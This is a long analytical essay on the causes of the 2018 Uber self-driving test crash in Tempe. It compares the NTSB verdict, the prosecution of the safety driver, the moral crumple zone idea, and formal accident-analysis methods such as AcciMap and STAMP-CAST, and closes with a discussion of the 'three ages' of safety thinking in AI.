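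Rules on how a car must behave could provide some of the agreed measures that NHTSA said it lacked in 2020. They would not necessarily cover the problem the NTSB found at ATG, which knew its software was unfinished and did too little to check on the operator who was supposed to make up for the software's shortcomings.

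## Which cause was treated as the main one, and on what grounds?

The NTSB found that the main cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. Its board adopted that finding by three votes to none, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. Yet some accounts of the finding state that the NTSB blamed Uber's safety culture.

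### The verdict

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by ATG as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to address their automation complacency. It described all three as a consequence of ATG's "inadequate safety culture". Two "further factors" were that the impaired pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

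The software is not on this list and appears only in the report's 19 findings. Five of these concern ATG's software or the Volvo systems that ATG switched off, but in none of them did the agency call the software a cause of the crash. In one, it found that ATG "did not adequately manage" the risk from its software's limitations, including the failure to classify Herzberg, which puts the fault in how the company managed that risk. In others, it found that the braking rules and the loss of Volvo's systems made testing riskier. The agency reasoned that any system under development will fail, and that the danger depends on what other protections are in place.

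This is a sensible way to judge a test program, but it makes it hard to count any test car's software as a cause, however badly its developers designed it. Some errors are unavoidable in an immature system, but ATG could have designed its software to keep an object's tracking history instead of discarding it.

The board also treated the causes as connected. It found that ATG's safety culture contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction", so the probable cause was partly an effect of something the board ranked lower. In *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), the European Transport Safety Council calls the driver's failure the "immediate cause". The board's verdict does not use that term, but the term describes its ranking well.

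### How safety culture came to be called the cause

The NTSB ranked safety culture among the contributing factors, not as the probable cause. Electrek's *NTSB faults Uber for “Inadequate Safety Culture,” also wants more from NHTSA*, published the day after the board met, wrongly called it the "leading probable cause". Some later papers on AI make the same mistake by presenting it as the official cause. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) was closer when it wrote that most of the blame went to Uber. The NTSB does not assign blame, but six of its findings are mainly about how ATG managed its operators and safety program, and only two are mainly about Vasquez's inattention.

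The mistake is easy to understand, because the headline of the NTSB's own announcement mentioned Uber's "inadequate safety culture" but not the driver. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the meeting by calling the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", the safety culture at ATG, Uber's self-driving unit. He also called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put safety first.

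These remarks were the chairman's own and not part of the verdict he voted for. The day after the vote, Sumwalt gave a Senate committee the causes in their official order. A draft of his testimony, written before the vote, lists them in the same order and in almost the same words, so the board evidently did not rearrange them at its meeting.

The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the verdict but filed a separate statement six days later. He refused to call the crash an accident, saying it was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He found automation complacency in both the driver and the company, and gave more attention than Sumwalt to Herzberg's role. He noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent between intersections. He expected to be accused of blaming the victim, and replied that everyone has some responsibility for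 their own safety.

His figures seem to be stronger evidence against ATG than against Herzberg. If most pedestrian deaths happen at night and away from intersections, a company that tests cars on city streets at night should plan to encounter pedestrians away from intersections.

### Charges, plea and settlement

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County, since the conflict no longer existed (Polk, 2019).

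Polk gave no reasons in the letter. She may have thought Uber's conduct mattered little to the outcome, or that it mattered a great deal but was not a crime. She made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings on ATG's safety culture. She did recommend more work on the case against the driver. She thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and wanted an expert to establish what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

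A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, dates the charge to 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offense was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

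At the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that Uber should share the blame. He argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once the company had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. The county attorney considered the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

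Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), Vasquez's case ended without a trial, and Uber never faced a charge. As a result, no court has weighed the causes of the crash against each other.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

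One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. News reports emphasized the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

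Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and not the technicians. She attributes this partly to the overdoses becoming public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more at risk of being blamed after a sudden, highly publicized accident.

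The Tempe crash was such an accident. Within days, television stations were repeating a video of Vasquez looking down, and coverage began to focus on her. The police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish published before the indictment and the NTSB's final report, so the later prosecution of Vasquez alone is some evidence for her account. The NTSB's report fits it less well, because Elish writes that in a moral crumple zone the technology "is maintained as faultless", and the NTSB described the software's faults at length, though it left them out of the verdict.

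The obvious reply, which Brady and Landsberg gave, is that Vasquez had a simple duty and knew that the company prohibited phones. She also had more control than the operators in Elish's other cases. The staff at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments and the Air France pilots had confusing alarms, while Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windshield and could have taken over by touching the brake. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she did not need to, since the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

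This reply shows that Vasquez bore some responsibility, but not that she bore all of it. Elish questions the role itself, in which a person watches a machine for hours and must act in the last few seconds. ATG designed that role, took away the second operator and seldom checked the video. The reply is also much weaker if Vasquez was reading work messages, as her lawyers say. Elish's idea therefore explains who was punished better than it explains what happened in the car. But Elish goes too far in calling the operator's responsibility "misattributed", since Vasquez looked away from the road for a third of the trip.

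### What a single change would have done

One way to compare the causes is to ask whether Herzberg would have survived if only one thing about that night had been different. The table shows this comparison for six changes, using the evidence on the software, the brakes, the driver and the company.

| Single change | Probable effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software keeps its tracking history | Might have prevented the crash | Weak. It rests on a rough calculation, and ATG simulated this change only together with others |
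| No action suppression | Little, because the software still would not have braked hard to soften a crash | Fairly strong. It follows from ATG's own braking rules |
| Volvo's automatic braking stays on | Would have prevented the crash or made it less severe | Fairly strong for a slower impact, moderate for prevention. Volvo's simulation and tests of real cars agree |
| The driver is attentive | Would probably have prevented the crash | Strong for a slower impact, fairly strong for prevention. The distances are known, but watchful drivers can still react late |
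| A second operator is in the car | Would probably have kept the driver's eyes on the road for longer | Moderate. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody has tested it |
| Supervisors check the video regularly | Might have led ATG to correct or replace Vasquez earlier | Weak. Nobody has published an analysis of her earlier shifts |

The row on action suppression is perhaps the most surprising, since the one-second delay is among the most criticized features of the software.

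The evidence is strongest for changes that would have taken effect in the last few seconds before the crash, because investigators know the car's speed and its distance from Herzberg during that time. It is weaker for changes to the company, whose effects depend on how people would have behaved over several months. The strength of the evidence reflects what can be measured and is a poor guide to how important each cause was. Regular checks could have affected all 254 operators at the Tempe center, while closer attention from Vasquez would have affected only her own shifts.

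### Why this test cannot rank the causes

Lawyers call a condition a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If an attentive driver would have prevented the crash, and Volvo's automatic braking would have too, then the driver's inattention and the lack of that braking were both but-for causes. The test doesn't rank causes, so it can't identify either as the main one.

It also counts far too many things as causes. The crash would not have happened if Vasquez had called in sick that evening, or if the city had never built the road, but nobody would list her going to work or the building of the road as a cause in an accident report.

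In other cases the test can miss rules that caused harm together, because it examines one change at a time. Either of ATG's two emergency rules, the one-second delay and the ban on braking hard merely to soften a crash, was enough to prevent useful braking. Removing only one would have made little difference, so neither passes the test alone.

Probabilities might seem to solve the problem, because they have degrees. In an invented example of 100 situations like the one in Tempe, an attentive driver would prevent 90 of the crashes, and Volvo's braking would prevent 80 percent of whatever crashes remained.

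- If ATG adds the attentive driver first, crashes fall from 100 to 10. Volvo's braking then prevents 8 more.
- If ATG adds Volvo's braking first, crashes fall from 100 to 20. The attentive driver then prevents 18 more.

The driver therefore prevents 90 crashes if the other safeguard is missing, but only 18 if it is already in place. Neither safeguard was working on the actual night. From that starting point, the driver would prevent 90 crashes and the other safeguard 80, which add up to more than the 100 crashes there were to prevent. These figures could help a company decide which safeguard to add next, but they do not show how to divide responsibility for a crash that has already happened.

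### Abnormality, rules and remedies

People who name a main cause must therefore use some further ground, even if they don't state it. The NTSB did not explain its ranking, but it probably considered how close each cause was to the impact. The driver's failure was the last thing that could easily have gone differently, and the agency had found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to act. Three other common grounds point to different causes.

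People often treat whatever was abnormal as the main cause. They blame a house fire on a faulty wire rather than on oxygen, because oxygen is always present. The NTSB treated the software's errors as something to expect in a test car. It also called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. If errors are normal in unfinished software and lapses are normal in the people who watch it, the abnormal factor was that Uber relied on one person and rarely checked on her. IndustryWeek noted that other companies put a second person in the car.

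"Abnormal" can also describe behavior that falls short of a standard, even if many people behave that way. In that sense, Vasquez's behavior was clearly abnormal if she was watching television, but less clearly so if she was answering her employer's messages.

Another ground for naming a main cause is that someone broke a rule, and this favors the company. Arizona law bars people from viewing television or video images while they drive, with some exceptions, and ATG's policy barred phones. Herzberg broke the law on crossing the road. ATG ignored its own policy on drug tests, but no law required it to check its video, employ a safety manager or put two people in a car. This ground points to individuals largely because legislators had written detailed rules for drivers and pedestrians and hardly any for companies that test self-driving cars. People must also use other grounds, since Herzberg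 broke a law and almost nobody calls her the main cause.

The remaining ground for treating a cause as the main one is that changing it would be the best way to prevent another crash. On this, the NTSB's recommendations are more informative than its verdict. All six went to organizations. Several address inattentive operators, but only by asking companies to plan for them or officials to check those plans. The NTSB did not recommend that operators pay more attention, which ATG's rules already required. Sumwalt also focused on organizations at the board meeting, where he urged other developers to build safety management systems and told them, "You do not have to have the crash first", according to TTNews' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*.

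This last ground seems the most fitting for an agency whose purpose is to prevent accidents, and it puts ATG and its regulators ahead of the driver. A prosecutor has to ask whether a particular person or company committed a crime, and may reasonably reach a different answer. The NTSB put the driver first in its verdict, and prosecutors also singled her out, but the agency addressed its recommendations to the organizations that could have made her inattention less dangerous.

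## Do formal accident analyses agree on the causes?

The NTSB did not explain how it ranked the causes of the crash. Safety researchers have applied about a dozen formal accident analysis methods to the crash, each with rules about what to look for and how to connect the findings. Most of the analyses found a combination of faults in the car, human errors and organizational failings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods have analysts look for organizational failings, and the later analyses borrow from the earlier ones.

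### Eight methods applied to one crash

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) applied eight methods to the crash in order to choose one for investigating road accidents in Britain. Britain has national bodies that investigate air, sea and rail accidents, but had none for its roads, where about 1,700 people die each year.

| Method | How it represents an accident | Main results for Tempe |
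|---|---|---|
| Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) | A timeline for each person or object | Changing classifications, disabled braking, and a driver who looked up half a second before impact |
| Fault tree analysis | Conditions that combined to produce the collision | An unsafe crossing, no emergency braking, and a driver who reacted too late |
| Bow-Tie | Threats and the defenses against them | Six threats, including an intoxicated pedestrian, an unlit street and a distracted driver |
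| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Activities whose variations combine | Problems in 7 of 13 activities, such as checking the road for traffic |
| Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) | Networks of tasks, information and social contacts | Failures in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information, and 5 of 19 people and objects |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS) | Failures at four levels, from unsafe acts up to the company | An overloaded driver, and a company that did not identify risky behavior in its test program |
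| Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP-CAST) | A hierarchy of controls | Missing standards and regulations, weak training, and no braking |
| AcciMap | Decisions and events at every level, joined by arrows | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards to the brick path on the median |

The results differ most in how far they extend beyond the crash scene. The STEP timeline begins when Vasquez drives out of the garage at 9:14 p.m., so a decision ATG made months earlier can appear only as a fact about the car. HFACS extends as far as the company. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST cover every level from the road to the government.

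The results also differ on the technology. The fault tree has three main branches: the pedestrian, the emergency braking and the driver. It omits the misclassification of Herzberg, and the only faults in the car it includes are the disabled emergency braking and the lack of a warning about the obstacle.

The fault tree is also logically flawed because it contains only AND gates, which mean that every condition below a gate was necessary. Stanton and colleagues left out OR gates because the tree represents a real event rather than a range of possible ones. But a real event can have more causes than were necessary to produce it. Either of ATG's two emergency braking rules was enough to prevent useful braking, so an accurate tree would join them with an OR gate. The tree also includes the need to monitor ATG's display as a necessary condition for the driver's late reaction, although Vasquez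 had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes.

In STAMP-CAST, an accident happens because someone failed to adequately control the level below. The STAMP-CAST diagram in Stanton's (2019) version of *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, published for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research organization, oddly lists among the failures that the police did not detect and arrest Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs. The diagram includes the police in a level for local supervision, so the analyst must ask what they failed to control. The Bow-Tie analysis similarly counts police vigilance for intoxicated road users among the defenses that failed.

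### The AcciMap, from government to the road

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997. The analyst begins with an Actor Map, a chart of the people, organizations and objects that could have influenced the accident, and then adds what each one did or failed to do. Stanton and colleagues used eight levels and 19 actors.

| Level | Actors | What the AcciMap includes |
|---|---|---|
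| International influences | International Organization for Standardization | No technical standard |
| National committees | Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) | No technical standards |
| Federal and state government | The federal, California and Arizona governments | Laws that allowed testing on public roads, and encouragement from Arizona's governor |
| Regulators | California and Arizona regulators | California's demand for permits and its decision to revoke the registrations of Uber's cars |
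| Company and local government | Uber, Volvo, urban planners | Competition to be first, and Uber's move to Arizona |
| Technical and operational management | Uber's engineers | The decision to disable Volvo's safety system, and eight-hour shifts with one driver |
| Driving processes | Driver, pedestrian | A driver who was watching a show and monitoring a display, and a pedestrian who crossed away from the crosswalk |
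| Equipment and environment | Car, road, median, junction, signs, bicycle | A car that classified Herzberg at the third attempt, and small, unlit signs |

The upper half of the map shows why Uber was testing in Tempe. The company had planned to test in California and argued that it needed no permit because a driver would be in the car. California's regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations, and Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state. Stanton and colleagues think he probably expected investment in the technology to bring economic growth.

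This is useful background, but not all of it clearly caused the crash. California's regulators were doing their job when they asked for permits, and their decision is in the map only because it led Uber to go elsewhere. If they had let the company stay, it might have tested the same software with the same single operator on a street in San Francisco. The arrows in an AcciMap show that one event influenced another, but not how strongly, or whether anyone did something wrong.

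Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap after scoring the methods on four sets of criteria. It covered all six system levels they considered essential, while most other methods covered four. It also reflected six of Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation, including that accidents have several contributing factors and that people at many levels create them. It missed the principle that a system can drift gradually from safe to unsafe, which is hard to show in a static diagram. It tied with fault tree analysis on methodological criteria and scored best on practical ones because it is quick, needs little training and requires only pen and paper.

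The scoring favored AcciMap because Rasmussen, who created the method, also supplied the system levels and the seven principles. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its high score on the principles is perhaps no surprise. They also based some of the ratings on their own expertise. But Stanton helped create the version of EAST in the comparison and still ranked it below AcciMap, so he was not simply promoting his own work.

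They also admit that there is little evidence for most of the methods that different analysts would get the same result (reliability) or that the result would be correct (validity). They call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria. Their comparison gives good reasons to think that AcciMap is broad and easy to use, but hardly any to think that it identifies the right causes.

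### Conclusions before the evidence

The study appeared before the NTSB's final report, so Stanton and colleagues relied on the agency's short preliminary report and on news coverage, which included the police findings. They did not have the full timeline of classifications, the explanation of action suppression, or most of the evidence on how ATG managed safety. In particular, they did not know that ATG had no dedicated safety manager, that its supervisors rarely watched the video of operators, or that it had caught 18 operators using phones.

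This led to some mistakes. The study describes the road as unlit, although the street lights were on. Like many news reports, it treats ATG's restriction on its own braking and the decision to switch off Volvo's system as the same thing. It also says the lack of standards left Uber without technical guidance on how to run tests. This overlooks SAE's 2015 guidelines, although guidelines are weaker than a standard.

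Stanton wrote that new details were unlikely to change the comparison of methods. That is probably true, but they matter a great deal for identifying the causes of the crash. The AcciMap covers where Uber chose to test in detail but includes little about how Uber supervised its operators, although the NTSB later considered supervision far more important.

The HFACS analysis included a failure by Uber to identify risky behavior by its drivers. The NTSB's findings later supported this, so the method may have helped the researchers find a real problem. But they might have written something similar about any company, because HFACS has a category for organizational influences and an analyst is likely to put something in it.

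### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) used much better evidence. It drew on 48 sources, 18 from the NTSB's investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 from the press. Macrae labeled each relevant factor, grouped the labels into broader concepts, and compared these with existing theories of accidents. The result was a framework of 24 patterns in five domains.

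- Structural risks come from the way parts of a system depend on each other. When ATG's software failed to classify Herzberg correctly, it could not predict her path, and so it did not plan to avoid her until it was too late.
- Organizational risks come from how people arrange and supervise the work. ATG reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- Technological risks come from the abilities and limits of the technology itself. The software lost an object's tracking history whenever it changed the classification.
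- Epistemic risks come from gaps in what people know about a system. ATG reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the sidewalk, and a manager complained that the fleet had outgrown the staff who analyzed such events.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and beliefs. Uber's former chief executive had said in 2016 that if the company was not among the first to have self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing", and ATG reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018.

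The first three examples rest on the NTSB's findings. The evidence for the epistemic and cultural examples is weaker because it comes mainly from press reports, some of which relied on unnamed employees.

The five domains also overlap, so they are not separate causes, and a count of the framework's entries would include some decisions two or three times. The move to a single operator is an organizational risk because it weakened supervision, and an epistemic one because it left fewer people to notice odd behavior by the car. Macrae mentions it a third time under culture, as a possible result of ATG's focus on miles driven. Action suppression is both a structural and a technological risk.

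Macrae describes the domains as deeply interrelated and the framework as provisional. He also says that he deliberately coded the evidence with sensitivity to existing theories and that each domain has its own theoretical background, so it is not surprising that the domains resemble the main theories of organizational accidents.

### Responsibility and bias

In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York analyze who was responsible for what. They build their model from statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where responsibility can mean having a duty, being a cause, being legally liable, or deserving moral blame or praise. They first draw the actors and their duties as they stood before the crash, then add a word such as "late" or "insufficient" to each duty that someone or something performed badly.

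In the finished model, ATG's insufficient risk analysis affects the software, which warns the safety driver late, and the driver then intervenes too late. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the shortcomings of others arguably increased the burden of risk on the driver. They warn that an operator in this position can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for what a system did, an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone.

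Their most useful result is a table that separates causes from liability. It lists eight findings, and they treat seven as causal. Four of the seven concern ATG's limited monitoring of drivers, poor risk analysis, deactivated braking and weak safety culture. They identified no legal duty that ATG had broken in any of these four cases, and no court tested its liability. The driver is the only person in the table with a criminal conviction.

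One of their moral judgments is harder to accept. They hold ATG morally responsible for its safety culture, but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, which they think may not have been voluntary because it was under heavy pressure to deliver. That pressure might excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a poor excuse for the company because its own leaders had set the targets.

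In *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, a European Safety and Reliability Conference paper, Appicharla (2025) analyzes the NTSB's report with a model first developed for railways. The model combines Reason's idea of latent failures with a standard chart of management failings and psychological research on biased judgment. Appicharla draws nine lessons, and in most of them attributes a failing to one or more biases. For example, ATG's designers relied on the operator to make up for the software's limitations, which Appicharla attributes to omission bias because they overlooked a well-known problem with leaving people the tasks that a machine cannot do.

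In the paper's best point, Appicharla argues that the NTSB did not establish the neural network's failure as a contributing cause, because it did not investigate the learning algorithms or whether the training data lacked suitable examples. This criticism is fair, since nobody has publicly explained why the software misclassified Herzberg. Of the formal analyses, this one disagrees most clearly with the NTSB about the technology.

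The claims about bias are much weaker. The NTSB's report describes what ATG's designers decided but contains little about how they reasoned, and a tight deadline or missing information can cause a bad decision as easily as bias can. Appicharla had also added bias as an eighth principle to Rasmussen's seven, so looking for it was built into the analysis.

These later studies share sources, so they don't independently confirm each other. Ryan and colleagues name Macrae's paper as one of their main sources, and Appicharla cites both Macrae and the study by Stanton and colleagues. The 2025 paper repeats the claim that Uber had no technical guidance for testing. All three also depend on the NTSB's final report, so its omissions, such as the missing explanation of the misclassification, carry over into each of them.

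### What you look for is what you find

Some safety researchers suspect that an investigation method shapes its own results. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined eight accident investigation manuals and concluded that the causes investigators found reflected the assumptions of the accident model behind the manual. Those causes then typically became the problems that people set out to fix.

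The Tempe analyses give plenty of reason for this suspicion. Ten of the 19 actors in the AcciMap are organizations. The analyst must consider how each actor contributed by acting or failing to act, so an organization can be counted as a contributor for doing nothing. In Macrae's framework, only 5 of the 24 patterns are in the technological domain. Neither ratio measures how much of the crash was organizational, because both depend on how the researchers defined their categories.

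A method can also exclude causes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) uses the crash as an example for structural causal models. Such a model takes some variables as given and defines each of the rest as a function of other variables, so an analyst can calculate whether one variable caused another in a particular case. But the model of the Tempe crash includes only three agents, Uber, Volvo and the safety driver, so no calculation could identify Arizona as a cause. The paper notes that "causes are always relative to a causal model", and that the model might be biased.

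*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) provides direct evidence of how much an analysis depends on the analyst. In its experiment, 30 safety practitioners analyzed the Tempe crash with AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. They trained on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, spent an hour on each analysis of the Tempe crash, and repeated everything four weeks later. The researchers gave them the contributory factors in advance (37 for AcciMap), so they only had to assign each one to a level of the system and draw the connections.

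Even so, the results correlated only weakly to moderately, between different people and between the same person's two attempts. Different people's results agreed significantly more under STAMP-CAST than under the other two methods, which is a reason to question the preference for AcciMap. The participants had only brief training, and experienced users might agree more. But the participants had an easier task than a real analyst, who has to find the factors first.

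Studies of other accidents have also found that analyses disagree. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. According to the summary in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, analysts who used STAMP-CAST shared 65 percent of their causal factors and those who used AcciMap shared 38 percent, while the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent. The same paper describes a healthcare study in which three teams used AcciMap on the same material and drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams identified factors close to the event more consistently than organizational ones.

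That last result matters most for Tempe because, if analysts agree least about organizational factors, a diagram showing many of them is weak evidence that organizations caused the crash.

The best reply is that the facts at each level do not depend on any of these methods. The NTSB did not need an AcciMap to establish from ATG's staffing that Vasquez was alone in the car, or from its disciplinary figures that other operators had used phones. Its investigators also checked whether the Volvo's brakes, driver fatigue or the emergency response had contributed, and found that none had, which makes the causes they did name more convincing. Similarly, the table by Ryan and colleagues includes the emergency services but gives them no causal role.

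This reply is persuasive about the facts, but it does not show that they caused the crash. There was no international standard for automated driving in 2018, and that would have been just as true if the car had stopped in time. Calling the missing standard a cause requires arguing that a standard would have changed what ATG did. That is doubtful, since voluntary guidelines already existed and the NTSB found no sign that the company had a safety plan of its own.

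The argument is much stronger for the decisions closest to the test program, such as removing the second operator and seldom checking the video, because they directly affected how closely anyone was watching Vasquez. The case against ATG therefore holds up fairly well even though the findings depend on the method used. The case against governments and standards bodies is weaker because it relies more on a method that has a place for them in every accident analysis.

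## Does the crash show all three ages at once?

The crash shows all three ages in the loose sense that it had technical, human and organizational causes. ATG's software misclassified Herzberg, its driver was looking down, and its managers rarely checked what drivers were doing. But people who write about the three ages of safety use "ages" to make different claims, and the crash bears on each claim differently.

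Some of these claims are about what safety specialists studied in a given period, some are about which kind of cause dominates a technology's accidents as it matures, and some are about which measures do the most good at a given time. ARPANSA's short history makes all three kinds of claim. It describes what safety managers focused on, states that most accidents in the first age came from failing technology, and presents the remedies of each age as an answer to what the previous age had left unsolved. *Safety management*, an online reference entry, covers only what specialists studied, and describes Hale and Hovden's scheme as ages in the development of safety thinking.

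One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if worker exhaustion caused most accidents in an industry, a cheap guard on a machine might still be the best remedy.

### What specialists looked at

The NTSB studied the software, the driver and the company in a single investigation, so it did not take up the three ages in order. News coverage of that investigation changed focus over time. Shortly before the board met in November 2019, WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported on the software's failure to recognize Herzberg and the limits of its braking. After the meeting, METRO Magazine reported that an "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to her death.

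Dobbe (2025) writes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that AI researchers still look mostly at the technology. Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. By that definition, the driver in Tempe would not have been part of the system.

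*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, is a more recent example. It describes the Tempe crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, "compounded by weak oversight". In response to this and other crashes, it proposes mostly technical remedies, such as software that recognizes unfamiliar situations and switches to cautious behavior.

Accident investigators had therefore reached the organizational age well before 2018, while much of AI research has arguably not left the technical one. Dobbe finds this understandable, because the people who build AI come mainly from software engineering and computer science and use the tools of those fields. New technologies have also often taken decades to develop mature safety practices. A field can therefore move through the ages in what it pays attention to, even if its accidents don't change in the same way.

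### The case for progression

ARPANSA writes that as hardware and software became more reliable, the human contribution to accidents became "ever more apparent". Dobbe cites Leveson's related argument that making components more reliable was a good way to improve safety when component failures caused most accidents. Dobbe uses this point to argue that reliability is no longer enough. Neither source claims that early AI accidents are mainly technical, but the same reasoning can support a good argument for the progression view.

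The argument is that ATG needed Vasquez as a safety driver only because its software was immature. With mature software, there would have been no driver to become distracted, no second operator to remove and no video for supervisors to neglect. The human and organizational failures would then all be consequences of a technical problem. ATG's later simulation supports this view. If the company's account is right, its newer software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, so it would not have mattered where the driver was looking.

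The progression view also allows for some early accidents with mixed causes. Suppose that 70 of the first 100 serious accidents with some technology have purely technical causes and 30 have mixed ones, and that the figures are reversed for a later 100. Technical causes would dominate at first and become less important later, as the view predicts, and Tempe could be one of the 30. One mixed accident is enough to refute the claim that all early accidents are purely technical, but not to show what share of them are or whether that share is falling.

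However, immature software explains why ATG needed a driver, but not why it left her alone. The company had put two people in each car earlier, when its software was presumably less capable. Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought ATG dropped the second person because the car was performing so well, although ATG gave other reasons. The NTSB also warned that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent.

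If they are right, the process ARPANSA describes was already under way at ATG. The software improved, people relied on it more, and the safeguards around it weakened. But this took months rather than decades, and it happened while the software still could not handle a pedestrian crossing a road.

The progression view may also be wrong about what comes later, at least for self-driving cars. It predicts that human and organizational causes will become more important, but a finished self-driving car has no safety driver. The NTSB notes that once a system is fully developed, the developer can stop requiring constant human monitoring. Without a driver, inattention at the wheel can't cause a crash, but nobody in the car can catch the software's mistakes. Technical causes might therefore become more important as the cars mature. Organizational causes would remain, since a company would still decide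 where and when to run the cars.

### The case for simultaneity

*Unsafe at any AUC* comes closest to stating outright that all three ages are present at once. It argues that AI safety is as social, organizational and cultural as safety in older complex systems, whatever the underlying technology. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2020) apply a similar argument to Tempe. Uber was in effect beta-testing its car in public and had to expect failures, so they consider the lack of adequate safety measures more important than the particular engineering errors.

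Raji and Dobbe wrongly state that the NTSB declared Uber's safety culture the official cause of the crash. But their main point matches the agency's reasoning that failures are normal in a test car and that the danger depends on its safeguards.

Robohub's *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* agrees. Its author had ridden in test cars that suddenly tried to drive off the road, and thinks developers must plan for failures as bad as the one in Tempe. But the article also calls detecting a pedestrian and stopping a very basic ability that even the simplest early prototypes should have. The car's failure to do so was therefore still a technical cause, even if such failures are expected, and the NTSB's reasoning adds an organizational one.

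Another argument that the crash shows all three ages at once is that AI developers did not have to discover human factors or safety management for themselves. TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* dates the rise of ergonomics to between 1950 and 1970. *Unsafe at any AUC* quotes a design principle from 1915 that if a worker's action is essential to safety, the machine should make it impossible to continue without that action. To support its claim that people are generally ineffective as backups to automation, it also cites a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, published 32 years before Uber founded ATG.

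This history shows that ATG could have avoided its mistakes, but not that AI accidents will typically involve similar ones. If anything, developers who know how human and organizational failures happen should have fewer of them.

The argument is stronger if it starts with the safeguards developers add because they expect machines to fail. In a test car, the main safeguard is a driver whom the company must train and supervise. If the driver corrects a software mistake, nobody is hurt and there is no accident to investigate. A serious crash will therefore usually involve a failure by both the software and the driver, and often poor supervision as well.

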